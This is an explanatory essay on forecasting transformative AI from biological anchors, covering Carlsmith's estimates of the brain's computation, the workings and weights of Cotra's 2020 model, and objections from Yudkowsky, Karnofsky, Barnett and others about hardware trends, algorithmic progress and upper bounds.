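Carlsmith used the name "functional method" for Moravec's approach of finding a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scaling up. Moravec had counted only the detection of edges and movement, but the retina also adjusts to changes in light and anticipates where a moving object is going. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's spikes would need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. From that range, Carlsmith got 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain, depending on whether he scaled by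 mass, neurons, synapses or energy. He treated this as weak evidence for higher requirements, since those networks may be much larger than necessary and it is unclear how much computation they would need for a whole retina.

Carlsmith also compared image classifiers with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. A classifier that named objects about as accurately as a person in a standard test needed only about 10^9 FLOP per image. But the visual cortex does far more than name objects, and in one study of monkeys, what the animal saw explained little of the activity in about half of the neurons recorded. He took the comparison as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 was not far too low.

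The limit method uses physics to set an upper limit on how much computation the brain can do. Landauer's principle, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020) applies to the brain, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Anders Sandberg used this minimum and the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts to calculate that the brain can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. This limit is so high that it rules out only the most extreme estimates.

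The communication method starts from how much information moves between neurons. AI Impacts estimated this amount and multiplied it by the ratio of computation to communication in some existing computers, which gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The method assumes that this ratio is similar in brains. Carlsmith had not vetted the figures.

Overall, he judged that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough for the brain's tasks, and that there was less than a 10% chance that they required more than 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times as much.

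### Running a mind and finding one

By these estimates, hardware was no longer scarce in 2020. Carlsmith put the V100's price at about $10,000, so ten of them would supply 10^15 FLOP/s for about $100,000. A single V100 already had roughly ten times the speed Moravec had wanted for that price in 1988, if his operations are comparable to FLOP. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, exceeded the top of Carlsmith's main range. These comparisons ignore memory and the speed at which data can move. Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths in his brain simulation, and had to regenerate the anatomy at every step.

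A fast enough computer still needs the right software. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, simulating those neurons would take about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of a V100's capacity. Yet as of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, although researchers had enough computing power.

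Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that software was necessary. Moravec argued that progress in AI kept pace with researchers' access to faster computers. He noted that robots began to drive long distances at speed in the 1990s, after their computers became up to 100 times faster. That history supports the view that slow hardware had been holding robotics back, but it doesn't show how long the software for a human-level mind would take to follow.

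Machine learning provides a way to quantify part of that difficulty, because developers use training to obtain software they do not know how to write. Training takes far more computation than running the finished software. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train. At one picture per second, the finished network would need more than 30 years to use as much computation as its training did. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing about five million games against itself.

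The compute needed to run a system still matters, because training consists largely of running it over and over. This is why Cotra used Carlsmith's work as an input to her own model. The uncertainty is larger for training compute, however. Under the scaling law with an exponent of 0.8, a tenfold larger network takes about 63 times the training compute, so Carlsmith's 10,000-fold range for the compute needed to run a brain-like system becomes a roughly 16-million-fold range for the compute needed to train one.

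## How does the biological-anchors model work?

Cotra's draft of July 2020 estimates when an AI project might be able to obtain the compute needed to train a transformative model. It starts with a figure for the brain's computing power close to Carlsmith's. Cotra then estimated how much compute the training would take with the algorithms and network designs of 2020, and how much a project could afford in each later year, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. The result is a probability, for every year up to 2100, that a project could by then afford as much compute as the training takes.

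According to the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, the model's key assumption is that training a network that uses about as much computation as a human brain will probably produce transformative AI. The assumption doesn't specify what counts as "training" a brain, which could mean one childhood or the whole history of animal life. Cotra therefore made six estimates, each based on a different biological anchor, and weighted them by how plausible she found them.

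### The training formula

Four of the six estimates use the same formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per *subjective second*, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Epoch AI explains that for a language model, this is the time needed to process three or four words. A system that performed 1,000 times as many FLOP per second as a brain, and read 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, would use about as many FLOP per subjective second as a person.

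Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s. She set F ten times higher, at about 10^16, because she expected the network designs of 2020 to be less efficient than a brain. Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the technologies tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. She chose the low end of that range partly because a transformative model could do without many of the skills that animals need to survive.

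P is the number of parameters. In typical networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP each time the network processes an input. Cotra thought 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would be enough, a range that covers the firing rate of synapses, the speed of human speech and the reaction time of a fighter pilot. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per subjective second. A model running at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, in the lower half of the range, because she expected developers to try to use fewer parameters to reduce the training data needed.

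The number of data points a model needs is K × P^α, where P is its number of parameters. Theory suggested an α of 1, and experiments had given values from under 0.4 to almost 1.4. Cotra settled on about 0.8, with a wide margin. In one worked example she set K at 1,700, so a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. If the model uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and each data point lasts one subjective second, training takes 10^16 × 1 × 6.5 × 10^14, or 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP.

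H is the length of a data point in subjective seconds, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. If each data point lasts a day instead of a second, training takes 86,400 times as much compute.

### Effective horizon length

Cotra called H the *effective horizon length*, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback immediately, so H is about a second or less. A model that handles customer service calls might need feedback on a whole call of a few minutes, although it could learn most of what it needs, such as grammar, from much shorter stretches.

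The effective horizon can also be much shorter than the task. A match of Dota, a team battle game, takes about 20 minutes. OpenAI's Dota program played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

Cotra thought every value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. Models with short horizons could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the economically valuable work people did, including routine coding, booking appointments and repetitive factory jobs. Her argument that a transformative model might need a much longer horizon has four steps:

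1. A single model that transformed the economy would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. It would have to replace workers in unfamiliar jobs or do research in fields that its training data did not cover.
2. Standard training methods are far less efficient. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play, while human professionals need a few years.
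3. Developers would therefore probably need *meta-learning*, in which ordinary training finds a model that has its own, more efficient way of learning.
4. Natural selection gave people this ability by selecting among animals over whole generations. To find out which of two similar models is the better learner, developers might also have to watch each of them learn for subjective months or years.

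She imagined training such a model by putting many copies of it in rich simulated worlds, where they would compete and cooperate in episodes lasting several subjective years. The copies would have to run far faster than human thought, or training would take too long.

In 2020, no model could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Cotra used her formula to argue that this was to be expected even if meta-learning could work, because training such a model would be so expensive. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million. This is a reasonable defence, but it also means that the failures of small models could not test the theory.

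She also gave several reasons why H might be short. People can reward behaviour they expect to bring benefits later, as adults praise children for doing homework. Developers might train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together to make decisions that require many steps. Some skills carry over from small problems to large ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. Some valuable work also comes in short episodes, such as a venture capitalist's decision to invest in a company or not.

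A model may also need only a few long examples, if what it has to learn from them is simple. Cotra imagined a simulated creature that has a complicated body and earns a reward only by moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to control its limbs takes a huge number of short examples, but "keep going left" is so simple that a few long ones are enough. The average horizon could therefore be much closer to one step than to 10,000.

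Another of her examples shows how strongly the mix of short- and long-horizon skills affects training compute. Suppose a fraction q of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder to skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is about 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody had measured q, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 multiplies the training compute by about 150,000.

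Cotra did not choose a single value for H. She divided the range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale and made each one an anchor:

- With a short horizon, a data point lasts from one second to about 17 minutes, and the median training requirement is about 10^31 FLOP.
- With a medium horizon, a data point lasts from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the median is about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.
- With a long horizon, a data point lasts from 12 days to 32 years, and the median is about 10^38 FLOP.

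These are the three *neural network anchors*. Putting the central values from the previous section into the formula gives about 2 × 10^32 FLOP for a typical short horizon of 32 seconds, which is 20 times Cotra's median. She combined whole probability distributions rather than single values, which may explain the difference.

### The genome anchor

The human genome contains about 750 million bytes of information, far less than a description of every synapse would take. Evolution searched among these compact genomes, which each build a large brain, rather than among all possible brains. The genome anchor assumes that developers could do something similar. Cotra kept F at 10^16 but set the number of parameters at 7.5 × 10^8, one for each byte. She used a horizon of 1 to 32 years because she assumed that the model would need an ability that evolution had selected for over generations. The median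 is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, less than for a medium horizon even though each data point lasts for years.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network like this. Each parameter would have to account for millions of FLOP per subjective second, compared with the usual figure of at most about 1,000. Researchers would have to copy the way a genome builds a brain, or invent something equally compact without understanding how biology does it. She was more sympathetic to reading the anchor as a guess about an ordinary network, with the size of the genome indicating how many of the data points must be long.

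She also tested the idea on mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If genome size determined the cost of meta-learning, training a model to pick up new video games would have cost less than $3 million in 2020. She thought the lack of such a model, given that low price, was substantial evidence against the anchor.

### Two anchors to work out by hand

The lifetime anchor compares training with growing up. Cotra assumed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

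10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That is only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raised the figure about a thousandfold, to 10^27, because machine learning systems learned much less efficiently than children. GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of play, yet neither was transformative. Babies may also be born with a grasp of faces, language or simple physics that a network has to learn. Christiano's comparison suggested a larger adjustment too, since the cost of *making* human technologies tended to be 1,000 to 100,000 times that of their natural counterparts. Cotra admitted that the thousandfold increase was somewhat arbitrary, and gave the distribution a long tail towards higher values.

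The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since neurons first appeared. That was about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For most of that time, Cotra assumed, the average ancestor was like a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. With about 10^21 such animals alive at any moment, their combined rate was 10^25 FLOP/s:

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

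The seven billion people alive when Cotra was writing would add about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, almost as much as the nematode worms, but the human population has been that large for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary history.

She did not adjust the central figure, although she thought a developer could improve on evolution by using smaller populations and cleaner tests of ability. She treated those improvements as offsetting anything her count had missed, such as the precursors of neurons, and called this "an easy fudge".

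*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* objects that natural selection acts on whole organisms and their surroundings, not on brains alone. It allows one calculation per atom per second and arrives at 10^70 FLOP, although the quantities it lists multiply to only about 10^60. The post argues that developers probably wouldn't need that much, since they have human brains to learn from. Replacing Cotra's 10^41 FLOP with a figure that large would also change her dates for the next few decades very little, because even 10^41 is out of reach until late in the century.

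### Ruling out compute that companies could already afford

Some of these distributions assigned a significant probability to amounts of compute that companies could already buy. The lifetime anchor, for example, implied a substantial probability that training a transformative model would take less compute than training AlphaStar, which cost about $1 million. Cotra argued that if it were that cheap, some company would already have trained one, or at least built models with a massive economic impact.

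She therefore *truncated* every distribution. She cut the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP, AlphaStar's level, to about zero and left values above 10^27 alone. Between the two, the reduction shrank steadily on a logarithmic scale, so a value of 10^25 kept about half its probability. She then rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median from 10^27 to about 10^28 FLOP. The short-horizon distribution lost about 10%, and the others lost less than 5%. Cotra also treated the loss as a reason to give an anchor less weight, since its prediction that transformative AI would need little compute had already partly failed.

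The argument assumes that companies would have recognised the opportunity. Cotra did not think markets were always efficient, but she argued that the lifetime anchor could be right only if they were making an extreme mistake. The economic value that AI added each year would have to jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions within a very short time, without investors or AI companies expecting it.

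### Weighing the anchors

Each weight is Cotra's probability that an anchor correctly describes the *smallest* amount of compute that would be enough with 2020 methods. If the short-horizon anchor were correct, the long-horizon anchor's median compute would also be enough, so she could start with the anchor that requires the most compute and work down.

Cotra gave a 90% chance that the amount of compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough to train transformative AI. Her main reason was that machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with vastly less compute than evolution used. Training AlphaStar took less computation than she estimated evolution performed in one second. If developers needed as much compute as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. She could see someone raising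 the 10% chance that more compute would be needed to 25%, but not to 50%.

She then gave an 80% chance that the compute estimated by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough. She considered a long horizon the "naive default" because it extended the trends of 2020 and assumed no shortcuts in training. If much more compute were needed, either current training methods could not find a transformative model at all or her estimates were far too low, and she saw no strong reason to be confident of either. She thought someone else could reasonably lower the 80% estimate to as little as a third.

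Her framework also implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which did not seem obviously wrong to her. This is a weak test because there is no agreed way to compare a language model with a bee.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, raised about 1,000-fold | 10^28 after truncation | 5% |
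| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, one parameter per byte of the genome, data points of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, data points of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
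| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution anchor predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

Cotra gave the medium horizon the most weight because she thought human feedback and similar shortcuts could plausibly cut a horizon of several months by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Reaching the short range would take a factor of 100,000 or more. Several researchers had told her, however, that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation used in training, and she gave the short horizon 20%. Epoch AI's guide instead lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one.

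Cotra wrote that her division of weight among the anchors was more debatable than the 90% total, and depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. The division also has a large effect on the forecast. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price she considered optimistic for 2020, the median training compute under the lifetime anchor would have cost about $100 billion. Under the short-horizon anchor, it would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world economy produced in a year.

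### What a project could afford

Cotra projected three trends from 2025 to 2100: better algorithms, cheaper computation and higher spending. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, each trend grows exponentially at first, then levels off, and she multiplied the three together to estimate the effective compute available in a given year.

To estimate algorithmic progress, Cotra started with a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years because researchers could not measure their progress towards a transformative model as directly as they could on image recognition. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She capped the total gain at between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor, because anchors with low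 requirements left less room for improvement. Hadshar, who compared these inputs with forecasts from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes Cotra as saying that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought about a million times as much. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the improvements she expected over roughly the first 20 years. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of three, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of six. Another factor of eight would come from a maturing industry, as slower progress let companies spread their costs over longer periods and produce at larger scale. Together, these improvements would make computation 144 times cheaper. Halving every 2.5 years would make it 256 times cheaper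 in 20 years, so the list accounts for most of the assumed fall.

Cotra had not interviewed hardware experts or read the semiconductor industry's technical forecasts. In a passage Hadshar quotes, she called her price forecasts the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken", and considered them most solid up to about 2040.

For spending, she counted only the final training run, not salaries or earlier experiments. The most expensive published run had cost about $1 million, and she guessed companies had already spent $2–8 million on unpublished ones. She expected the largest run to cost $1 billion by 2025. After that, according to Epoch AI and *Examining Evolution*, she assumed spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. It would then grow only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year.

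The cap on spending is based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a government could spend a little under 1% of GDP each year for about four years. Cotra thought transformative AI would be worth more to a country than either project, so she allowed 1% a year for five years. If the final training run took a fifth of that total, it would cost 1% of one year's GDP, or about $200 billion for the United States in 2020.

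### How the model produces a year

For each year, the model calculates how much effective compute the best-funded project could afford. It then finds the share of each anchor's distribution that lies below that amount, multiplies that share by the anchor's weight, and adds up the results.

For example, *Examining Evolution* estimates that under Cotra's trends, the largest project in 2050 would have about 10^13 times as much effective compute as the largest in 2020. Higher spending contributes a factor of about 10^6, including about 10^3 from the jump to $1 billion by 2025. Cheaper chips and better algorithms contribute about 10^3.5 each. Since AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP, a project in 2050 could use the equivalent of about 10^36 FLOP.

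If every anchor's median were right, 10^36 FLOP would be enough under the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, whose weights add up to 65%. The model's probability for 2050 is lower, about 47%, because each anchor covers a wide range of requirements. 10^36 FLOP is only about 30 times the medium-horizon median, so much of that distribution lies above what the project could afford. Smaller parts of the long-horizon and evolution distributions lie below it, but these anchors have little weight.

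The same calculation explains why the model gives a probability of only about 8% for 2030. On Cotra's assumptions, a project in that year would spend almost $6 billion, enough to buy the equivalent of roughly 10^29 FLOP. This is more than the median for the lifetime anchor, which has a weight of only 5%, but about one-hundredth of the median for the short horizon.

The same trends determine how far an error in the required compute would move the date. While spending doubles every two years, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a requirement ten times higher delays the date by about two and a half years. Once spending reaches its cap, in the early 2040s, growth slows to about 1.8-fold a year, and the same error delays the date by about four years. Two estimates of the horizon length that differ by a factor of a thousand therefore give dates roughly 8 to 12 years apart, as long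 as prices and algorithms keep improving at the assumed rates.

Epoch AI's table of the results lists the probability of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. The probability never reaches 90% this century because Cotra assumed that if none of the anchors was enough, transformative AI would not arrive before 2100. According to *Examining Evolution*, every anchor except evolution reaches a 50% chance by 2060, and the evolution anchor reaches it in about 2090.

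### Cotra's adjustments to the result

Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. After trying other assumptions, she found medians as early as 2040 and as late as 2080 plausible. Hadshar reports that Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible.

She thought the model overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, because regulation, problems with reliability or a lack of suitable data could hold up a project that had enough compute. She thought its probabilities for late in the century were too low, because researchers would have had decades to find cheaper routes than scaling up the networks of 2020. She guessed that these errors roughly cancelled out around the middle of the century, so she was willing to use a date for affordable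 compute as her date for transformative AI.

The model also keeps each anchor's weight fixed over time. Cotra expected methods for shortening the horizon to improve, making it more plausible to reduce it to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would give short horizons more weight in later years. That would raise the probabilities for those years even if chips, budgets and the brain estimate stayed the same.

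## What were the main objections to biological anchors, and how were they answered?

Cotra released her report as a draft for comment, and critics questioned both the idea of dating AI from biology and the way she turned the anchors into probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about advanced AI since the 1990s, made the most sweeping criticism. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote an imaginary debate with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, and argued that Cotra should have discarded the whole model instead of refining it.

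### Is nature's computation relevant?

Yudkowsky argued that the brain's FLOP/s is no better a guide to when human-level AI will arrive than its wattage. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and the brain compensates by running huge numbers of neurons in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another, so it can solve some problems with far fewer operations in total.

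He also argued that the date of AGI depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can graph only the first of these. Biology adds one data point, the computing power that evolution needed, but evolution works very differently from engineers.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI improved steadily as it used more power, showed roughly insect-like abilities at insect-level power, and began to master vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thought computation came much closer to meeting these conditions than power did.

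Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), illustrated the danger of choosing the wrong quantity with an invented Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space, extrapolates the growth of ocean liners, and predicts spaceships for 2052, when ships will be as big as the Moon. Making a ship bigger does not bring it closer to reaching orbit, whereas researchers had measured neural networks improving as they received more compute. Yudkowsky's comparison with watts therefore does not show that computation is irrelevant, though it does show that a count of the brain's operations needs a conversion rate before it can be applied to machines. Cotra had to estimate that rate from loose comparisons between human technologies and natural ones. Alexander found those comparisons reassuring because nature's advantage was usually only a few orders of magnitude, but he noted that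 they varied by a factor of 100,000.

### Do earlier failures count against the model?

Yudkowsky saw Cotra's forecast as one of many that put strong AI about 30 years away. He cited the writer Charles Platt's half-joking law that every forecast does this. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and in 2020 Cotra estimated about 2050. Yudkowsky suspected that the model produced a reasonable-sounding date because inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress were loosely constrained.

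Matthew Barnett, a commenter on Karnofsky's reply, tested the law on a collection of past forecasts. A trend line through all the forecasts fitted the law poorly and implied that a forecast made in 2020 should have been more than 30 years out. When he left out every predicted date after 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, the median forecast was 25 years out. Karnofsky added that people drew different dates from Cotra's model. His own median was 40 years away, and several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less.

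Karnofsky also thought Moravec's record was better than Yudkowsky implied. Yudkowsky said Moravec had predicted strong AI for 2010, though some commenters read *Mind Children* as giving that date only for a supercomputer with enough power. Karnofsky argued that even a forecast of 2010 to 2020 would look impressive for 1988 if transformative AI arrived around 2060, since most people at the time didn't expect it at all. This defence depends on when transformative AI would arrive, which nobody knew. Platt's law is also inconclusive, because it gives a reason to suspect Cotra's inputs without identifying one that is wrong.

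### Would new methods make the trends useless?

Yudkowsky did not expect developers to train a brain-sized network in the way Cotra had described, because developers look for the cheapest way to reach a goal. He thought they would find another method, and that nobody could use a trend line to predict when. He pointed to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how customers would rate films. In 2007 the winning entry combined 107 models, because programmers had no standard way to turn much more computation into better results until deep learning provided one within a few years.

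Yudkowsky proposed a test of the claim that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years. At that rate, AI would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone using only the methods of 2006 should be able to match any AI of 2021 with about 50 times the compute. The same rate implies that those methods could have reached professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the compute used by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which Yudkowsky did not believe.

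Cotra replied in the discussion below his essay that her figure for a given year assumes a team that can invent new methods, rather than one that runs that year's methods unchanged. She imagined a team about the size of AlphaGo's, with as much money as it needs and two to five years to work on the problem. On that definition, she thought a good team could have reached AlphaGo's level several years earlier with significantly more compute. Her answer makes the claim about Go less absurd, but it also makes the requirement very hard to measure, because it now depends on what people could invent over several years.

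Other commenters defended the emphasis on compute. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, so compute probably explained more of the progress. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range in which extra compute helps, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range. Vanessa Kosoy asked why one smooth relationship between compute and performance should hold across very different algorithms.

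Christiano's figures on chess support both sides. With a modern chess program, someone could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over 1,000. But better software mattered far more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could barely use the extra computation. Transformative AI is likewise a level that no existing program has reached, so the second comparison is closer to Cotra's problem. It supports Yudkowsky's view that steadily lowering the compute estimate to account for better algorithms can miss the advance that matters.

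Yudkowsky also claimed that Cotra's dates were too late, which is harder to establish. A new method may need more compute than the old one, as deep learning needed far more than Moravec had allowed for. Yudkowsky replied that knowledge accumulates, so the compute needed by the most efficient known method keeps falling. In 1960, researchers with an unlimited computer might have had no better method than replaying evolution, which would have taken perhaps 10^43 operations. Training by gradual adjustment had since reduced that by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expected the compute needed by later methods to fall closer to the amount a single brain uses.

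Cotra's model already includes a fall of this kind. Yudkowsky therefore needed to show that the fall would be faster than she assumed, but he gave no rate. Karnofsky noted that deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he would not confidently bet on a new approach being dominant by 2040. Astral Codex Ten's later retrospective credited most of the improvement since 2020 to compute.

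### Can an upper bound also be a best guess?

Shortly before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, Karnofsky had explained his own reading of the model in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major factor that affects temperature, Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, so he did not treat its median as the most likely date. He also expected transformative AI to come from narrow systems that spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work, rather than from one gigantic run of trial and error.

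On this reading, the model estimates when the brute-force route becomes affordable. If developers find a cheaper route first, transformative AI comes sooner. The date is therefore a *soft upper bound*, meaning that arrival much later would be surprising but not impossible.

Karnofsky used his judgment to turn this into probabilities. He reasoned that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain, even on tasks where a single attempt takes enormous computation, and would have had 40 years to work on everything else. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, which on most topics would lead him to give a probability of 60–65%. He lowered it to 50% because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof, and he could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75%. He gave a probability of at least 10% by 2036 and about two thirds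 by 2100.

Yudkowsky's essay already contained two answers to the idea of a soft upper bound. First, the bound holds only if the brute-force route works, and he suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Second, he objected to using a predictable overestimate as a median. Someone who calculates the computation needed to replay evolution knows that engineers will probably find a method that needs less, so they cannot claim that the true requirement is equally likely to be higher or lower. Likewise, if 2050 is a soft upper bound, more than half of the probability should fall before 2050.

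Cotra had noticed the problem. Karnofsky quotes her as writing that if the brute-force route was feasible, her probabilities should be underestimates. The calculation itself supports treating them only as a lower bound. She still treated them as "a rough central estimate", which makes sense only if, as she guessed, the model's errors in each direction cancel out.

Yudkowsky's own argument was open to a charge of inconsistency: if the brute-force route would probably fail, he could not use its cost to show that 2050 was too late. In the essay he had the imaginary Open Philanthropy raise this objection, and he admitted that there was "some justice" to it. He replied that the biological estimate gives very little information about timing, and that his own view of AI, which he reached by other means, implies an earlier date. He said his behaviour suggested a median well before 2050, but he declined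 to give a year or a distribution, which left critics little to examine.

The bounding interpretation works best as an argument against people who think transformative AI is centuries away. It gives much less support to a forecast of any particular decade. Karnofsky accepted that the model gave no reason for someone who expected transformative AI soon on unrelated grounds to change their mind.

A commenter on his reply, greghb, raised a more serious problem for the bound. Plentiful compute is not enough if developers have no data or practice environments to teach a model the necessary skills. greghb thought GPT-3's developers were lucky because its task was to predict the next word, and a huge amount of text already existed. Learning physics would help a model predict the answers at the back of a textbook, but nobody knew whether existing text contained enough information to teach it physics,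 or had a good way to tell whether it had learned any.

Another commenter thought money could solve much of the data problem. A company that spent $10 billion on compute for one training run could, for a tenth as much, pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year each to build environments and collect data for five years. Karnofsky called the problem one of the most compelling objections to the model and found it stronger than the points Yudkowsky had emphasised. He expected companies to turn to data once compute was no longer scarce, for example by recording researchers at work or having AIs compete with one another. These remedies are plausible, but nobody had estimated their cost as Cotra had for compute. The upper bound therefore depends on an informal judgment that a few decades would be long enough.

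### How much depends on cheaper chips?

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model's conclusion rests on Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips, and on a few inputs that Cotra had researched only lightly. The forecast year depends on these projections as well as on her more careful work on brains and genomes.

Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, questioned Cotra's assumption that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for about 50 years, since it had recently been halving only every three to four. Cotra gave some weight to the faster historical trend because it had lasted longer and survived changes in technology, and because an adviser had told her that Nvidia's newest chip was a large improvement. Barnett found these reasons weak. He saw only about a 20% chance that a robustly faster decline in prices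 would begin within 20 years and continue for another 30.

The difference grows with time. Over 30 years, computation becomes about 4,000 times cheaper if its price halves every 2.5 years, but only about 380 times cheaper if its price halves every 3.5 years. Over 50 years, the figures are about one million and 20,000.

A commenter on Barnett's post gave another reason to expect a slowdown. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. One factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, by about 2080 one factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year, so factory costs must stop growing this fast well before then. Another commenter replied that each factory had also become more productive, which had kept the cost per chip fairly steady. A third pointed out that chips designed for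 AI could get cheaper faster than chips in general for perhaps a decade.

Karnofsky responded in *Replies to Ancient Tweets* that Cotra had already run a conservative version of the model. Among other cautious assumptions, it has the price of computing halve only every 3.5 years and stop falling once computing is 10,000 times as efficient as it was then. It still gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Barnett answered that a median of 2100 falls within this century "by the slimmest of margins".

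In his own version of the model, Alexander slowed the fall in computing prices to a halving every 3.5 years, cut maximum spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But he also assumed faster algorithmic progress and gave the lifetime anchor more weight, which both bring the date forward, so his test doesn't show that the model is insensitive to hardware.

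The conservative run is more revealing because it shows that Cotra could delay the median by almost 50 years by changing her assumptions about the future, without changing her estimate of the brain. The broad claim that transformative AI is about as likely as not this century still holds, though narrowly, if nostalgebraist's objection is accepted, but a date near 2050 then holds only if the lightly researched inputs are roughly right.

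### Is the forecast too confident?

Barnett also objected that Cotra used wide distributions for the compute required, but projected prices, spending and algorithmic progress along single paths for each anchor. Her final probabilities therefore left out her uncertainty about those paths.

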